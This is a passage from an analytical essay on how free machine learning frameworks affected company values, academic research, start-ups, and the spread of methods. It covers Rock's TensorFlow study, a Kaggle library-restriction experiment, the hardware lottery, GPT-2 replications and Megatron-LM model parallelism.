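| All except Google | By amount | $7.2–11.2 million per 1% more AI skill | $2.7–4.4 million |
| Same, without the fifth with the most AI skill | By amount | $3.1–3.3 million per 1% more AI skill | $1.6–1.7 million |
| 605 companies with any AI skill | Yes or no | $1.6 billion per company | $0.75 billion |
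| 60 companies with deep learning skill | Yes or no | $14.3 billion per company | $4.9 billion |

The estimate of about $11 million is the one that controls for the widest range of other skills. It fell to $7.2 million when Rock also controlled for each company's market value in the previous quarter, in case share prices were already rising.

The figure of about $3.3 million describes companies with moderate AI skill, because it leaves out the top fifth. Fewer than half of the companies had any AI skill at launch, so those that remain are moderate users and companies with none. The estimate is about 70% smaller than when the top fifth is included, and it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

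Rock made the billion-dollar estimates with a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. It compares the AI users with a group of companies without AI skill, weighted so that the two groups' values moved in parallel before the launch. The 60 companies in the last row had staff who listed deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, as a skill. The margin of error for their estimated gain is wide, from about $5 billion to $24 billion each.

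Something else in late 2015 might have lifted every company with technical staff. To check, Rock repeated the analysis with placebo skills, which a deep learning framework should not have made more valuable. He tried management, advertising, data science, linear regression and A/B testing (showing two versions of a product to different users). None of their estimates jumped at the launch, although those for linear regression and A/B testing edged up. The estimate for deep learning did jump, but the earlier ones were so imprecise that he concedes the jump may be noise.

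### Cheaper engineers or better companies?

Rock found no evidence that investors paid more for these companies because TensorFlow had made them more productive. Between 2014 and 2017, more AI skill was not associated with significantly more revenue or value added from the same assets and staff. He also found that companies whose employees did work that machine learning could change gained no value at the launch, and that their value slipped toward the end of 2017.

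That left the explanation in the supermarket example. Companies had paid for data systems and ways of working when AI engineers were scarce, and these assets became worth more once investors expected engineers to be plentiful. Rock calls this "a diagnosis of exclusion", so its strength depends on how complete his list of alternatives was. He had no data on pay, so he could not check whether AI engineers became cheaper.

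Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, offer another explanation that fits his results. They think companies with AI staff grow by developing new products. That would raise the companies' value without raising their productivity, because they also spend more to make and sell the products.

Another weakness is that quarterly data can't separate the effect of TensorFlow's launch from that of anything else that happened in late 2015. Rock shows that web searches for deep learning, activity around AI software on GitHub and new deep learning skills on LinkedIn all rose sharply around the launch, but he accepts that a different event could have caused the increases. Companies with AI skills had also tended to outperform the others before the launch.

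The size of the effect is also hard to believe. Sixty companies gaining $14.3 billion each makes about $860 billion, which is a lot to attribute to one free library when Torch, Caffe and Theano were already available. The estimate probably includes some of the general rise of large technology companies, which were the heaviest users of AI. The study gives good reason to think that investors began to value AI-ready companies more highly in late 2015 and that a small number of companies got most of the increase, but it is much less certain how much of the increase TensorFlow caused.

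### Companies that were already large

Babina and colleagues followed US companies from 2010 to 2018 and measured their investment in AI by the share of their staff with AI skills. They used 180 million job advertisements and the job histories of 535 million people. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI investment, enough to move an average company ahead of roughly five in six, was associated with 19.5% more sales, 18.1% more employees and a 22.3% higher market value. The growth came two to three years after the investment. Sales per worker did not change, but the companies registered more trademarks and product patents.

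Growing companies can afford more AI staff, so their growth could explain the AI investment. To address this, the researchers looked at where companies had recruited before 2010, when few wanted AI staff. Companies with ties to universities strong in AI research later found it easier to hire AI graduates, and they grew faster. This is decent evidence that the AI investment caused some of the growth. It also adds recruiting networks to the scarce things that gain value when the software is free.

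The link between AI and growth was much stronger in companies that were already large, and industries that invested more in AI became more concentrated. Babina and colleagues suggest that large companies benefit more because they have more data, much as Brookings argued about the big online platforms.

Acharya, Shao and Xu, in *AI and Productivity*, reach a more hopeful conclusion for smaller companies. They followed 2,600 US companies with patents from 2011 to 2021 and recorded when each first installed AI products. After adopting AI, companies were about 8.9% more productive relative to those that had not, and they filed more and better patents. Patenting improved no more in large or cash-rich companies than in others, and it improved most in companies with a narrow range of business.

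Babina and colleagues counted specialist staff, while Acharya and colleagues counted installed products, which a company can often use without many specialists. Small companies may do better when they buy AI than when they build it. Neither study isolates the effect of free frameworks, which would have helped both the companies building AI and the suppliers selling it.

### Workers and students

If free frameworks make AI engineers cheaper, those who already have AI skills lose pay, but programmers who learn them because of the framework can gain. In Rock's model, people learn a skill when the extra pay exceeds the cost of learning it. Suppose AI skill adds $15,000 a year to a programmer's pay, but learning it and keeping up would take time and effort worth $20,000 a year. She doesn't learn it. A simpler framework cuts the cost to $10,000, so she does. Many others do the same and the extra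 pay drops to $12,000, but she is still $2,000 a year better off. A specialist who had already mastered the older, harder tools earns $3,000 a year less than before.

Demand for machine learning skills grew, so free frameworks did not necessarily hurt specialists. Job advertisements mentioning machine learning rose from 0.1% to 0.5% of all advertisements between 2013 and 2020, according to figures Rock cites. By 2018, some leading researchers were earning more than $1 million a year. Beginners clearly gained from free frameworks, and there is little sign that established experts suffered.

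Students can practise for free on the software that employers use, which earlier generations of engineers often could not. But they still need expertise that the software doesn't teach. Ahmed and Wahed (2020) argue in *The De-democratization of AI* that much of this expertise is unwritten because researchers only partly understand why deep learning works. People learn it during a doctorate or through years of practice, and access to plenty of chips helps. Companies have the chips and pay better. Large companies hired 180 professors away from North American universities between 2004 and 2018, and *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites an estimate that 70% of new AI doctorates go straight into industry. Universities that lose these people have fewer experts to teach their students.

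The value of knowing a framework is also changing. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes how software developers have taken up coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little human help, since more capable models appeared in late 2025. An agent can write an ordinary PyTorch training loop, so fluency in the framework's commands probably counts for less with employers than it did in 2016. Judging whether an experiment makes sense is harder to delegate. A student can download PyTorch for free but may need an expensive monthly subscription to one of the best agents to work with it as quickly as a professional does.

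### Academic scientists

Scientists at universities have had free frameworks for as long as anyone, yet the research has shifted toward companies and a few rich universities. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Their turning point is 2012, when a deep learning model trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest and much of the field took up the method. Using 47 conferences outside AI as a guide, they estimated how many papers each group would have published at ten AI conferences without that shock, and compared the estimates with the real numbers:

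| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | 44 more |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 40 more |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | No significant difference |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 14 fewer |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 6 fewer |

The lower-ranked universities published less than Ahmed and Wahed would have expected, but not necessarily less than they had before 2012. Some of the numbers depend on which university ranking is used. With a different one, the top 50 gained 19 papers instead of 40, and the shortfall for universities ranked 301–500 was no longer significant. The overall split between the top and the middle remained.

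This design tests the effect of deep learning's rise, not of free frameworks. Torch was free before 2012, and TensorFlow came out in 2015. The companies' lead grew most from 2016 onward, when anyone could download TensorFlow, so free software did not close the gap. The gap might have been wider without it, because universities would have had to write their own software or pay for it. Ahmed and Wahed attribute much of the gap to unequal access to computing power, although the same companies also had more data and could pay higher salaries.

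Some universities got access to chips by working with companies. After 2012, joint papers by companies and top-50 universities rose by about 26 per conference per year, compared with about 4 for all the universities ranked 301–500. *Investigating Industry--Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also found much more joint work than around 2010. Eight of the top ten universities and academies on its list are Chinese, so this route is open to more than famous American universities, though it favours institutions that companies already want to work with.

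Academic AI researchers are still short of chips. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), those who answered a 2024 survey could typically use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Industry produced nearly 90% of that year's notable AI models, and the research group Epoch AI identified none from academia.

Evidence from published papers looks less bleak. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that papers using more computing power tended to get more citations, but found no strong link between computing power and whether researchers worked in universities or companies. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title after examining leading papers on language processing. Big technology companies funded only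 10% of the papers at top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, according to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), and public and non-profit bodies are still the main funders.

These studies count only papers that were written, so they miss scientists who drop an idea because it needs a thousand GPUs or who choose a question that needs less computing from the start. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how groups without large computers can work on efficient methods, small models and applications, but may be unable to check what companies say about their most advanced systems. PyTorch is enough for the smaller-scale work, much of which is valuable, but it doesn't give a university the computing power to repeat a training run that took thousands of chips.

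Free frameworks help most with maintenance. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) reports that academic software often stops working when its authors change jobs or their funding ends. A physicist who builds on PyTorch relies on paid engineers at several companies to maintain most of the code. She still has to maintain her own code and pay for computing, and the same paper calls cloud computing for leading-edge research prohibitively expensive.

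### Start-ups

A new company can use the same PyTorch as Meta without paying for a licence, and can rent chips instead of buying them. The best evidence on whether free code leads to more new companies covers open-source software in general. *Open Source Software and Global Entrepreneurship* (Wright, Nagle and Greenstein, 2023) compares each country's GitHub contributions with the number of technology companies founded there a year later. The version in Wright's doctoral dissertation covers 207 countries from 2000 to 2016. A 1% increase in code contributions was associated with 0.2% to 0.4% more new IT companies.

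The link was stronger in countries with higher incomes and more skilled people. Wright and colleagues found no sign that free software made up for a lack of either, and they write of "a human capital prerequisite". Their tests are consistent with open source causing the increase but don't prove it. They counted contributions, so their measure leaves out start-ups that only download free code.

A free framework gives a start-up no advantage over its competitors, because they can download it too. A start-up with rare data or unusual knowledge of an industry can keep some of the gain from using the framework. One without either will probably have to pass the gain on to customers through lower prices.

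Costs also rise once the product works. Distributing an ordinary software library costs almost nothing, but Tan and colleagues point out that a company running a large model for many users has to pay for GPUs continuously. Services that already have many users also collect feedback that improves their models, and they rarely share it. Free software therefore mostly lowers a start-up's cost of trying an idea.

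### Small countries

Free frameworks let small countries build models that large companies have little reason to make, such as models for their own languages. Tan and colleagues list several European examples, including FinGPT for Finnish, GPT-SW3 for Swedish and NorMistral for Norwegian. The developers trained these models mainly on publicly funded supercomputers. Public computing time was split among so many projects that none had enough to train a frontier model, and European developers are now turning to shared models that cover many languages.

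Countries without a shared supercomputer have fewer options. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites an estimate that Africa has less than 1% of the world's AI computing power. Researchers there can download the same frameworks as anyone else but often depend on occasional grants of cloud credit to run them.

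## How does free code bring a method to new users?

New machine learning methods usually appear first in papers. Before other people can use a method, someone has to write a program that implements it, make it fast enough to be useful, find the mistakes and teach people to use it. Free frameworks make all of these jobs easier, some much more than others. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, is a good example because so much of its development from paper to product was public.

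### From a paper to a working program

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a way to translate sentences. Its main operation, attention, mixes information from other words into each word. Every word gets three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To process one word, the model multiplies its query by another word's key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get a score. It divides each score by the square root of the key's length, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and uses the shares as weights to average the values.

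Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is processing "it" in a sentence that mentions a dog and a street. The query for "it" is (1, 1, 1, 1), the key for "dog" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "street" is (1, 1, 0, 0). The scores are 4 and 2, and dividing by √4 gives 2 and 1. To get the shares, the model raises e (about 2.718) to each scaled score and divides by the total, so "dog" gets 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73 and "street" gets 0.27. If the value for "dog" is 10 and the value for "street" is 0, the weighted sum is 7.3.

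Training also needs the slope of that result with respect to every number used to compute it. For the dog's scaled score, the slope is 10 × 0.73 × 0.27, or about 2. The original transformer ran eight of these operations in parallel in each attention layer and stacked many layers. Automatic differentiation computes all the slopes, so users don't have to do most of the mathematics by hand.

The framework also removes most of the tuning for the chip. All the scores for a sentence come from one matrix multiplication, and every framework has fast kernels for that. Vaswani and colleagues considered another form of attention that in theory needed a similar amount of computation, but preferred theirs partly because highly optimised matrix code already existed. According to a footnote, two of them also spent "countless long days" on a library, tensor2tensor, which replaced the team's earlier code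 and sped up its research enormously.

Outsiders still had to write the program. Ten months after the paper came out, Rush (2018) noted in *The Annotated Transformer* that the paper was clearly written but had a reputation for being hard to implement correctly. He rebuilt the model in about 400 lines of PyTorch and published the code alongside the paper's text in a notebook that anyone could open and run on Google's free GPUs. This made the model easier to teach as well as to program, since thousands of readers could learn from one person's explanation and change the code to see what happened.

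PyTorch could not supply everything in those 400 lines. The transformer trains well only if the step size rises slowly and then falls. With the paper's formula, it is about 0.00007 at step 400, peaks at 0.0007 at step 4,000 and drops to 0.00014 by step 100,000. Rush added a note that this part was "very important". If a programmer gets it wrong, the model learns badly but no error message appears. A fuller version of the code, from a translation project Rush worked on, scored 26.9 on the paper's English–German test, compared with 27.3 for the paper's standard model and 28.4 for a larger one. The score, called BLEU, measures overlap with human translations on a scale up to 100. In the published version of his notebook, Rush wrote that most papers give enough detail for replication, but that good results may still be hard to get.

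Frameworks help with debugging because a programmer can stop a PyTorch program at any line and look at the numbers. When OpenAI (2020) announced that it would standardise on PyTorch, it reported that the switch had cut the time to try out an idea in generative modelling from weeks to days, but it didn't explain how it measured this. OpenAI had already been using several frameworks, so the figure reflects the gain from switching to a more convenient one. The gain over having no framework would presumably be larger.

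### From a program to a library function and a product

A library goes further than a framework by packaging whole models. *Transformers* (Wolf, Debut and colleagues, 2019) described Hugging Face's free library of that name, which runs on PyTorch and, in its early years, also ran on TensorFlow. A user could load a French language model with two lines of code. By mid-2020 users had contributed 2,097 models to the library's website. Someone had to get the details of each design right only once, and everyone who used the library got the tested version.

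Two of the paper's examples show that what new users can do with free code depends on what else is free. The Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory, used the library to train a model for scientific text, but had to supply the text and the computing power. Plotly, a company that makes data dashboards, wanted to summarise documents automatically. It found and deployed a model already trained for the task, and Wolf and colleagues report that this took no machine learning expertise. Plotly could skip the training because it downloaded weights as well as code. With only the code, it would have had to supply text and computing power, as the Allen Institute did.

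A product also has to run reliably for many users. Facebook used to do its research in PyTorch and run its products on a separate framework, Caffe2, so engineers had to move models between them. Meta's *PyTorch builds the future of AI and machine learning at Facebook* describes how PyTorch 1.0 merged the two. According to SiliconANGLE (2021), a technology news site, Facebook said that a single framework let it deploy new models in minutes instead of weeks. This is Facebook's claim about its own tool, but the saving is plausible because rewriting a finished model in a second framework is slow and error-prone.

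Much of the work on a product lies outside the framework. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), an interview study of machine learning engineers, divides their work into preparing data, experimenting, evaluating and deploying, and monitoring the model and responding to problems. A framework helps most with the experiments. A bank that uses one still has to find out for itself when its customers' behaviour has changed and its fraud model has started to miss fraud.

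### What 23 practitioners reported

*How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI* (Langenkamp and Yue, 2022) examines how free tools affect the field as a whole. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell report that the research included interviews with 23 people who build or study machine learning models, all of whom called open-source tools a crucial part of their work.

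The researchers concluded that free tools have three main effects, one of which is standardisation. In 2016 several frameworks had a large share of users, but everyone they interviewed used PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX. People also settled on the same kinds of model. By 2022 anyone with the right hardware could download a model with more than 170 billion adjustable numbers, whereas a decade earlier working with a model of a million had been a substantial engineering feat. Such downloads depend as much on released weights as on free software, and the study treats the two together.

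Open-source frameworks also make experimentation easier. Ready-made debugging tools save hours, and a flexible framework makes some ideas easier to think of. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a network whose structure follows the grammar of each sentence. Its shape changes with the input, which is awkward with the fixed graphs of early TensorFlow. They call such designs "previously unimaginable" with fixed graphs. That is too strong, since a determined programmer could have written one without a framework, though it would have taken much longer.

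Finally, free code creates communities. Users answer each other's questions and write tutorials, and some start to fix bugs. The researchers heard several stories of users who became major contributors and were then hired by the company behind the project.

Interviews like these can help show how a tool might change people's work, but they are a poor way to measure how much it does. The study interviewed only 23 people, all of whom had learned one of the main frameworks, so it includes no one who tried and gave up. None of them could describe what the field would have been like without free tools. The researchers acknowledge some of these limits, writing for example that they have a "general sense" that people find jobs through these communities but have not measured it.

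In *How Open Source Machine Learning Software Shapes AI*, the master's thesis behind the project, Langenkamp (2022) used data on code contributions to estimate the cost of the software and compared it with the economic benefits. He concluded that the average dollar spent corresponds to at least $100 of economic value, or about $30 billion in total in 2022. Together, these figures imply spending of no more than about $300 million. The ratio is an average over all the software already written, so it doesn't show how much value another dollar from a company or government would create. It also depends on how much of the value of AI products is credited to the free software in them, and companies would have built some of those products with paid tools if free ones hadn't existed.

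### Why a map instead of a formula

Researchers often describe AI progress as the result of several inputs. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, proposed an "AI production function" that depends on computing power, talent, data, investment and time. Economists commonly write such a function by raising each input to some power and multiplying the results. With made-up powers, for example, progress might equal compute^0.5 × data^0.3 × talent^0.2. Doubling compute would then multiply progress by 2^0.5, or about 1.41, for any fixed amounts of data and talent.

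Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell object that the formula's inputs are not independent. If a laboratory with 1,000 Nvidia chips buys 1,000 equally powerful chips from a new manufacturer, the formula predicts 41% more progress. But if the laboratory's framework has no kernels for the new chips, the laboratory gains nothing until somebody writes them. Improving the framework would make both the chips faster and the engineers more productive, and the formula has no term for that. They also point out that people who use the formula tend to equate AI with deep learning, while some other kinds of AI need far less data.

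Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell prefer a Wardley map, a diagram that business strategists use. It starts with a task and lists the capabilities the task needs, then what each of those depends on. For building deep learning models, the first level contains frameworks, pretrained models, data and hardware. Frameworks depend on compilers, which depend on a common format for describing models and finally on the chip. The map also shows how mature each capability is, and they expect effort to move toward the least developed ones.

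The map is better for seeing what would stop working if one piece were missing. But it has no quantities, so it can't show whether a better compiler matters more than 10% more data, and people can reasonably disagree about where each item goes. An economist could also repair the formula by letting software multiply the effect of compute, but measuring how much software contributes is hard and takes an experiment.

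### An experiment on taking tools away

For *Nailing Prediction*, Yue, Hamilton and Bojinov ran a private 48-hour contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. They recruited teams of one or two people from leading American universities, most of them master's students. The teams used information such as each pump's location, type and funder to predict which water pumps in Tanzania were working. Slides by Bojinov, Yue and Hamilton give the details.

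The researchers randomly split 122 teams into two groups of 61. One group could use any software library. The other could use libraries to prepare the data, but not to run any model more advanced than a simple linear one. It could write its own versions of those models. Automatic checks found no rule-breaking. Of the 122 teams, 68 submitted a score, 31 from one group and 37 from the other.

The researchers scored predictions by log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes. A team that gives a pump a 90% chance of working loses −ln(0.9) = 0.11 points if it works and −ln(0.1) = 2.30 if it doesn't. The researchers rescaled the scores so that a basic guess counted as 0 and the best entry as 1. Restricting the libraries lowered teams' scores by almost 30% of that range. For example, if the basic guess lost 0.69 points per pump and the best entry lost 0.39, the restriction would add about 0.09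 points per pump to a team's loss. The abstract describes the difference as "30% better in log-loss error", which is easy to misread as a 30% cut in the error itself.

To measure how much the libraries helped, the researchers retrained the winning models on progressively smaller parts of the data. Losing the libraries hurt performance as much as losing 85% to 90% of the training examples. Both groups of teams put in similar effort, so the restricted teams had not given up.

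Skilled and unskilled teams gained about equally from the libraries when the researchers counted all kinds of skill together, but not when they separated general skill from specific skill. General skill meant broad experience in solving statistical problems, such as from a past job as a data scientist. Specific skill meant knowing how to build models with the standard tools. Teams with strong general skills lost less when they couldn't use the libraries, and teams with strong specific skills gained the most from having them.

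The winning entries fit this pattern. The best restricted team used judgement to construct more informative inputs from the data for a simple model. The best unrestricted team tried several ready-made methods and kept the one that scored highest. A library can therefore replace some of an expert's intuition, but only for somebody who knows how to use the library. A person with neither skill would probably gain little from a free download, but someone who has taken a good course in the tools may gain a lot.

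The contest produced only 68 scores, so its comparisons between kinds of skill rest on small groups. The libraries that mattered were for decision trees, which suit tables of data, so the result doesn't apply directly to PyTorch. The contest also lasted only two days. A company could spend months rebuilding a missing tool, which would make the loss smaller, but a modern framework is so large that it would take far longer to rebuild than a decision tree.

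### Do free tools favour deep learning?

If tools matter this much, the methods with the best tools will attract more users than they would on merit alone. Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell think this has happened with deep learning. They compare PyTorch with FastDownward, the most popular free program for automated planning, a branch of AI in which software searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A PyTorch user with a problem can usually solve it with one web search. FastDownward users had to download a compressed bundle and configure it by hand. When Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell searched the web for its error messages, they mostly found nothing and had to turn to the project's own forum.

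In a search of the job site Indeed, more than 15,000 advertisements mentioned "deep learning", 40 mentioned "probabilistic programming" and 8 mentioned "automated planning". Students can see which of these leads to a job. The companies that hire them pay for better tools, which attract more students.

The numbers show how lopsided the field was in 2022, but not why. Employers would also advertise for deep learning if it solved more of their problems. The search may also have missed planning jobs that companies describe as scheduling or logistics.

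Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, makes a broader version of the argument in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She uses the term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning, which the available hardware and software at first held back. Researchers had the essential training method by the 1980s and had combined it with image-processing networks by 1989, but ordinary processors moved data too slowly for the matrix multiplications. AI researchers' favourite languages, LISP and Prolog, suited programs built from logical rules, and most people who worked on neural networks had to write in lower-level languages. Neural networks took off only after researchers began to use GPUs, which companies had developed for graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a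 network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Hooker worries that deep learning now has the advantage that logical rules once had. She cites capsule networks, which were designed to cope better with rotated objects in images. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which engineers had optimised for matrix multiplication. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop, so manufacturers built for methods that already had customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about choices within deep learning, where chips built for transformers may hold back text diffusion, another way to generate text.

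The obvious reply is that deep learning won because it worked better. The transformer's first results support this:

| Model | English–German score (BLEU) | Estimated training cost (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier translation system | 24.6 | 23 × 10^18 |
| Best earlier convolutional model | 25.2 | 9.6 × 10^18 |
| Best earlier single model | 26.0 | 20 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, standard | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
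| Transformer, large | 28.4 | 23 × 10^18 |

The standard transformer beat every earlier system in the table with about a third of the training computation of the least demanding one. But those earlier systems were also neural networks, so the results are not evidence about planning or logic. Some of the advantage also came from the hardware. Older recurrent networks read a sentence one word at a time, whereas a transformer processes all the words at once, which suits a GPU. On a 30-word sentence, by Vaswani and colleagues' rough count, a transformer does about a seventeenth as much arithmetic per layer as a recurrent network of the same width. On a 5,000-word document, the same count gives the transformer about ten times more arithmetic. It still finishes quickly on a chip that does thousands of calculations in parallel, so for long texts it is hard to separate the method's success from the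 chip's design.

The timing supports the reply, at least for frameworks, because deep learning's ImageNet win came three years before TensorFlow. Neural network researchers had made do with poor tools and built better ones, including Torch, because they thought the method would work. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that the influence runs both ways, since researchers can design algorithms for hardware that doesn't exist yet and so create a market for it. Free frameworks also support other methods when people find them useful. The best unrestricted team in the pump contest won with a free decision-tree library and no neural network.

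Better evidence would come from changing the tools while leaving the method alone. Researchers could build a planning program as polished as PyTorch and give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of teams, as Yue and colleagues did with modelling libraries. If those teams kept using it and did well, poor tools had been holding planning back, but if they returned to deep learning, the method was the problem. Researchers could also write fast kernels for neglected designs such as capsule networks and compare accuracy at equal compute. Hooker herself admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have fared on different hardware. I think the evidence best fits a modest version of the claim, that deep learning got ahead on results once GPUs were available and free tools then widened its lead by an amount nobody has measured.

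### The 2022 forecast

Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell expected frameworks to stop being the bottleneck. They thought PyTorch and TensorFlow had become so similar that competition would move to the surrounding software, especially compilers and tools for large pretrained models and for handling data. They quoted Soumith Chintala, one of PyTorch's creators, who predicted that "the next war is compilers".

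Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announced that the library would drop TensorFlow and rely on PyTorch alone. The library had grown from 40 model designs to more than 400 in five years, with one to three models added each week. Hugging Face was working on faster kernels, running models for many users at once, and storing weights in fewer digits to save memory. Developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, said that the shared library let them spend less time rewriting models and more time on kernels. Hugging Face also reports over 3 million installations a day, up from 20,000, but automated systems reinstall software constantly, so installations are a poor measure of how many people use the library.

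The detailed predictions, which Langenkamp and Hadfield-Menell published with probabilities, have done less well:

| Prediction for 2027 | Probability they gave | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch and JAX among the top three frameworks | 75% | On course |
| Python the most popular language for machine learning | 90% | On course |
| ONNX the dominant common format for models | 70% | Doubtful |
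| None of the five largest publicly disclosed language models open-sourced | 80% | Probably wrong |
| The three most popular data-tool platforms largely proprietary | 70% | Unclear |

ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks and chips, is still in use, but Hugging Face lists ONNX's software as one of more than a dozen partners. The company's current documentation, *Transformers*, describes the library of that name as the "pivot across frameworks", meaning that a model defined there will work with most programs for training and running models. ONNX and Transformers do somewhat different jobs, but developers now work from a shared reference that is mostly PyTorch code.

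The prediction about large models failed partly because many leading companies stopped publishing the size of their models, so open-weight models rank near the top among those with disclosed sizes. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that in October 2026 the library added Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that its French developer trained on 3,800 advanced Nvidia chips.

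Frameworks have also become less of an obstacle because AI systems now write much of the code, a factor the 2022 forecast left out. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Turning a paper into 400 lines of working PyTorch is roughly that kind of task. Working code is much easier to get than chips on the scale of Mistral's 3,800.

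## How much did free code speed the spread of large language models?

Large language models are the best documented case for judging how much free code matters, because OpenAI tried to withhold one and several groups publicly rebuilt it. The fullest account is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

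In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer that continues any text a user gives it. The largest version had 1.5 billion adjustable numbers, a lot for the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write disinformation in bulk, so it published the weights of a small version first and larger ones over the following months, watching for misuse in between. It also published code defining the model's structure, but not the code that trained it. This plan became known as the staged release, and other groups caught up before it had run its course:

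| 2019 | Who | Model | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion adjustable numbers | A small version |
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Grover, built to write and detect fake news, in similar sizes | Training code and smaller versions (the largest followed in September) |
| June | Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany | An attempt at the full GPT-2 | Leahy announced a release, then decided against it |
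| August | Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, Brown University | 1.5 billion | Weights |
| August | Nvidia | Megatron, 8.3 billion | Training code, no weights |
| September | Salesforce | CTRL, 1.6 billion | Weights |
| November | OpenAI | GPT-2, 1.5 billion | Weights |

Leahy had never used TensorFlow or a transformer before, and he spent about 200 hours on the project. He estimated that OpenAI's published code gave him 80% of what he needed. He wrote the rest, including the code that read the data and ran the training. His model was far weaker than GPT-2. Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little text and probably missed some important training settings. Leahy held the model back after a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute convinced him that laboratories should be able to delay a release without being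 mocked.

Gokaslan and Cohen trained ten models with computing worth about $500,000, and the first was the best. Gokaslan told Shevlane that a more frugal team willing to wait more than a month could have done it for under $10,000.

Google subsidized the computing for all of these projects because it wanted researchers to publish impressive models that ran on its TPUs. It gave Leahy about $43,000 worth, covered Gokaslan and Cohen's bill, and supported the Grover and Salesforce projects. According to Gokaslan, a programmer with TPUs could use basic TensorFlow commands and pay for the computing, whereas GPUs took much more code. For a while, then, the easy way to build a model like GPT-2 was to use Google's hardware.

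Nvidia removed that advantage when it published the Megatron code, which trained the same kind of model on its GPUs. Gokaslan thought that a high school student with this code and enough money could train one. Nobody tested this, but he had just trained such a model without it. Nvidia sells GPUs, so it benefits from giving away code that increases demand for them. Releasing the model's weights would have let people skip the training, and someone at OpenAI told Shevlane that Nvidia also withheld them to avoid bad publicity.

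The Megatron release doesn't explain how GPT-2-sized models spread, since the Washington and Brown teams had already trained theirs without it. Shevlane calls the staged release of GPT-2 a partial success, estimating that it was four to seven months before a malicious user could have downloaded a model comparable to the largest version. Existing frameworks, a published description of the model and free computing were enough to end the delay. The Megatron code mattered more for the larger models that followed, which did not fit on a single chip.

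### Splitting a model across chips

Training takes much more memory than the weights alone. The computer also stores each weight's gradient, and Adam, a widely used training algorithm, keeps two more numbers per weight. At four bytes each, these four numbers take 16 bytes per weight. Nvidia's model with 8.3 billion weights therefore needed about 133 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results, while Nvidia's GPUs held 32 gigabytes each. Nvidia could not use the simple method of sharing work, which gives every GPU a full copy of the model.

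Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, cut each layer into slices and gave each chip one slice. The hard part is choosing the cut so that the chips rarely have to wait for each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that part of a layer takes two inputs, 1 and 2, and computes two intermediate numbers:

- 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5
- −4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = −2

It then replaces negative numbers with 0 (the real model uses a smoother rule), which leaves 5 and 0. Finally it computes 2 × 5 + 3 × 0 = 10.

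Two chips could each take one input. The first would get 3 and −4, and the second 2 and 2. Each would have only part of each intermediate number, so they would have to exchange results before replacing negatives with zero. If they skipped the exchange, the first chip would turn its numbers into 3 and 0, the second would keep 2 and 2, and the final answer would be 2 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 16.

Megatron-LM gives each chip one intermediate number instead. The first chip computes 5 and the second computes −2. Each chip can then replace a negative number with zero and apply its final weight without data from the other, which gives 10 and 0. The chips communicate once, to add these results. Attention is even easier to divide, because a transformer already runs several attention operations in parallel and each chip can take some of them. A full layer needs only two exchanges in the forward pass and two in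 the backward pass. Shoeybi and colleagues had every chip repeat the small calculations that all the chips need, because this took less time than sending the results around.

The researchers split each copy of the model across eight GPUs and ran 64 such groups in parallel on different text. One GPU training a smaller model had performed 39 trillion operations a second, so 512 perfectly coordinated GPUs would have performed about 20,000 trillion. The system reached 15,100 trillion, or 76% of that.

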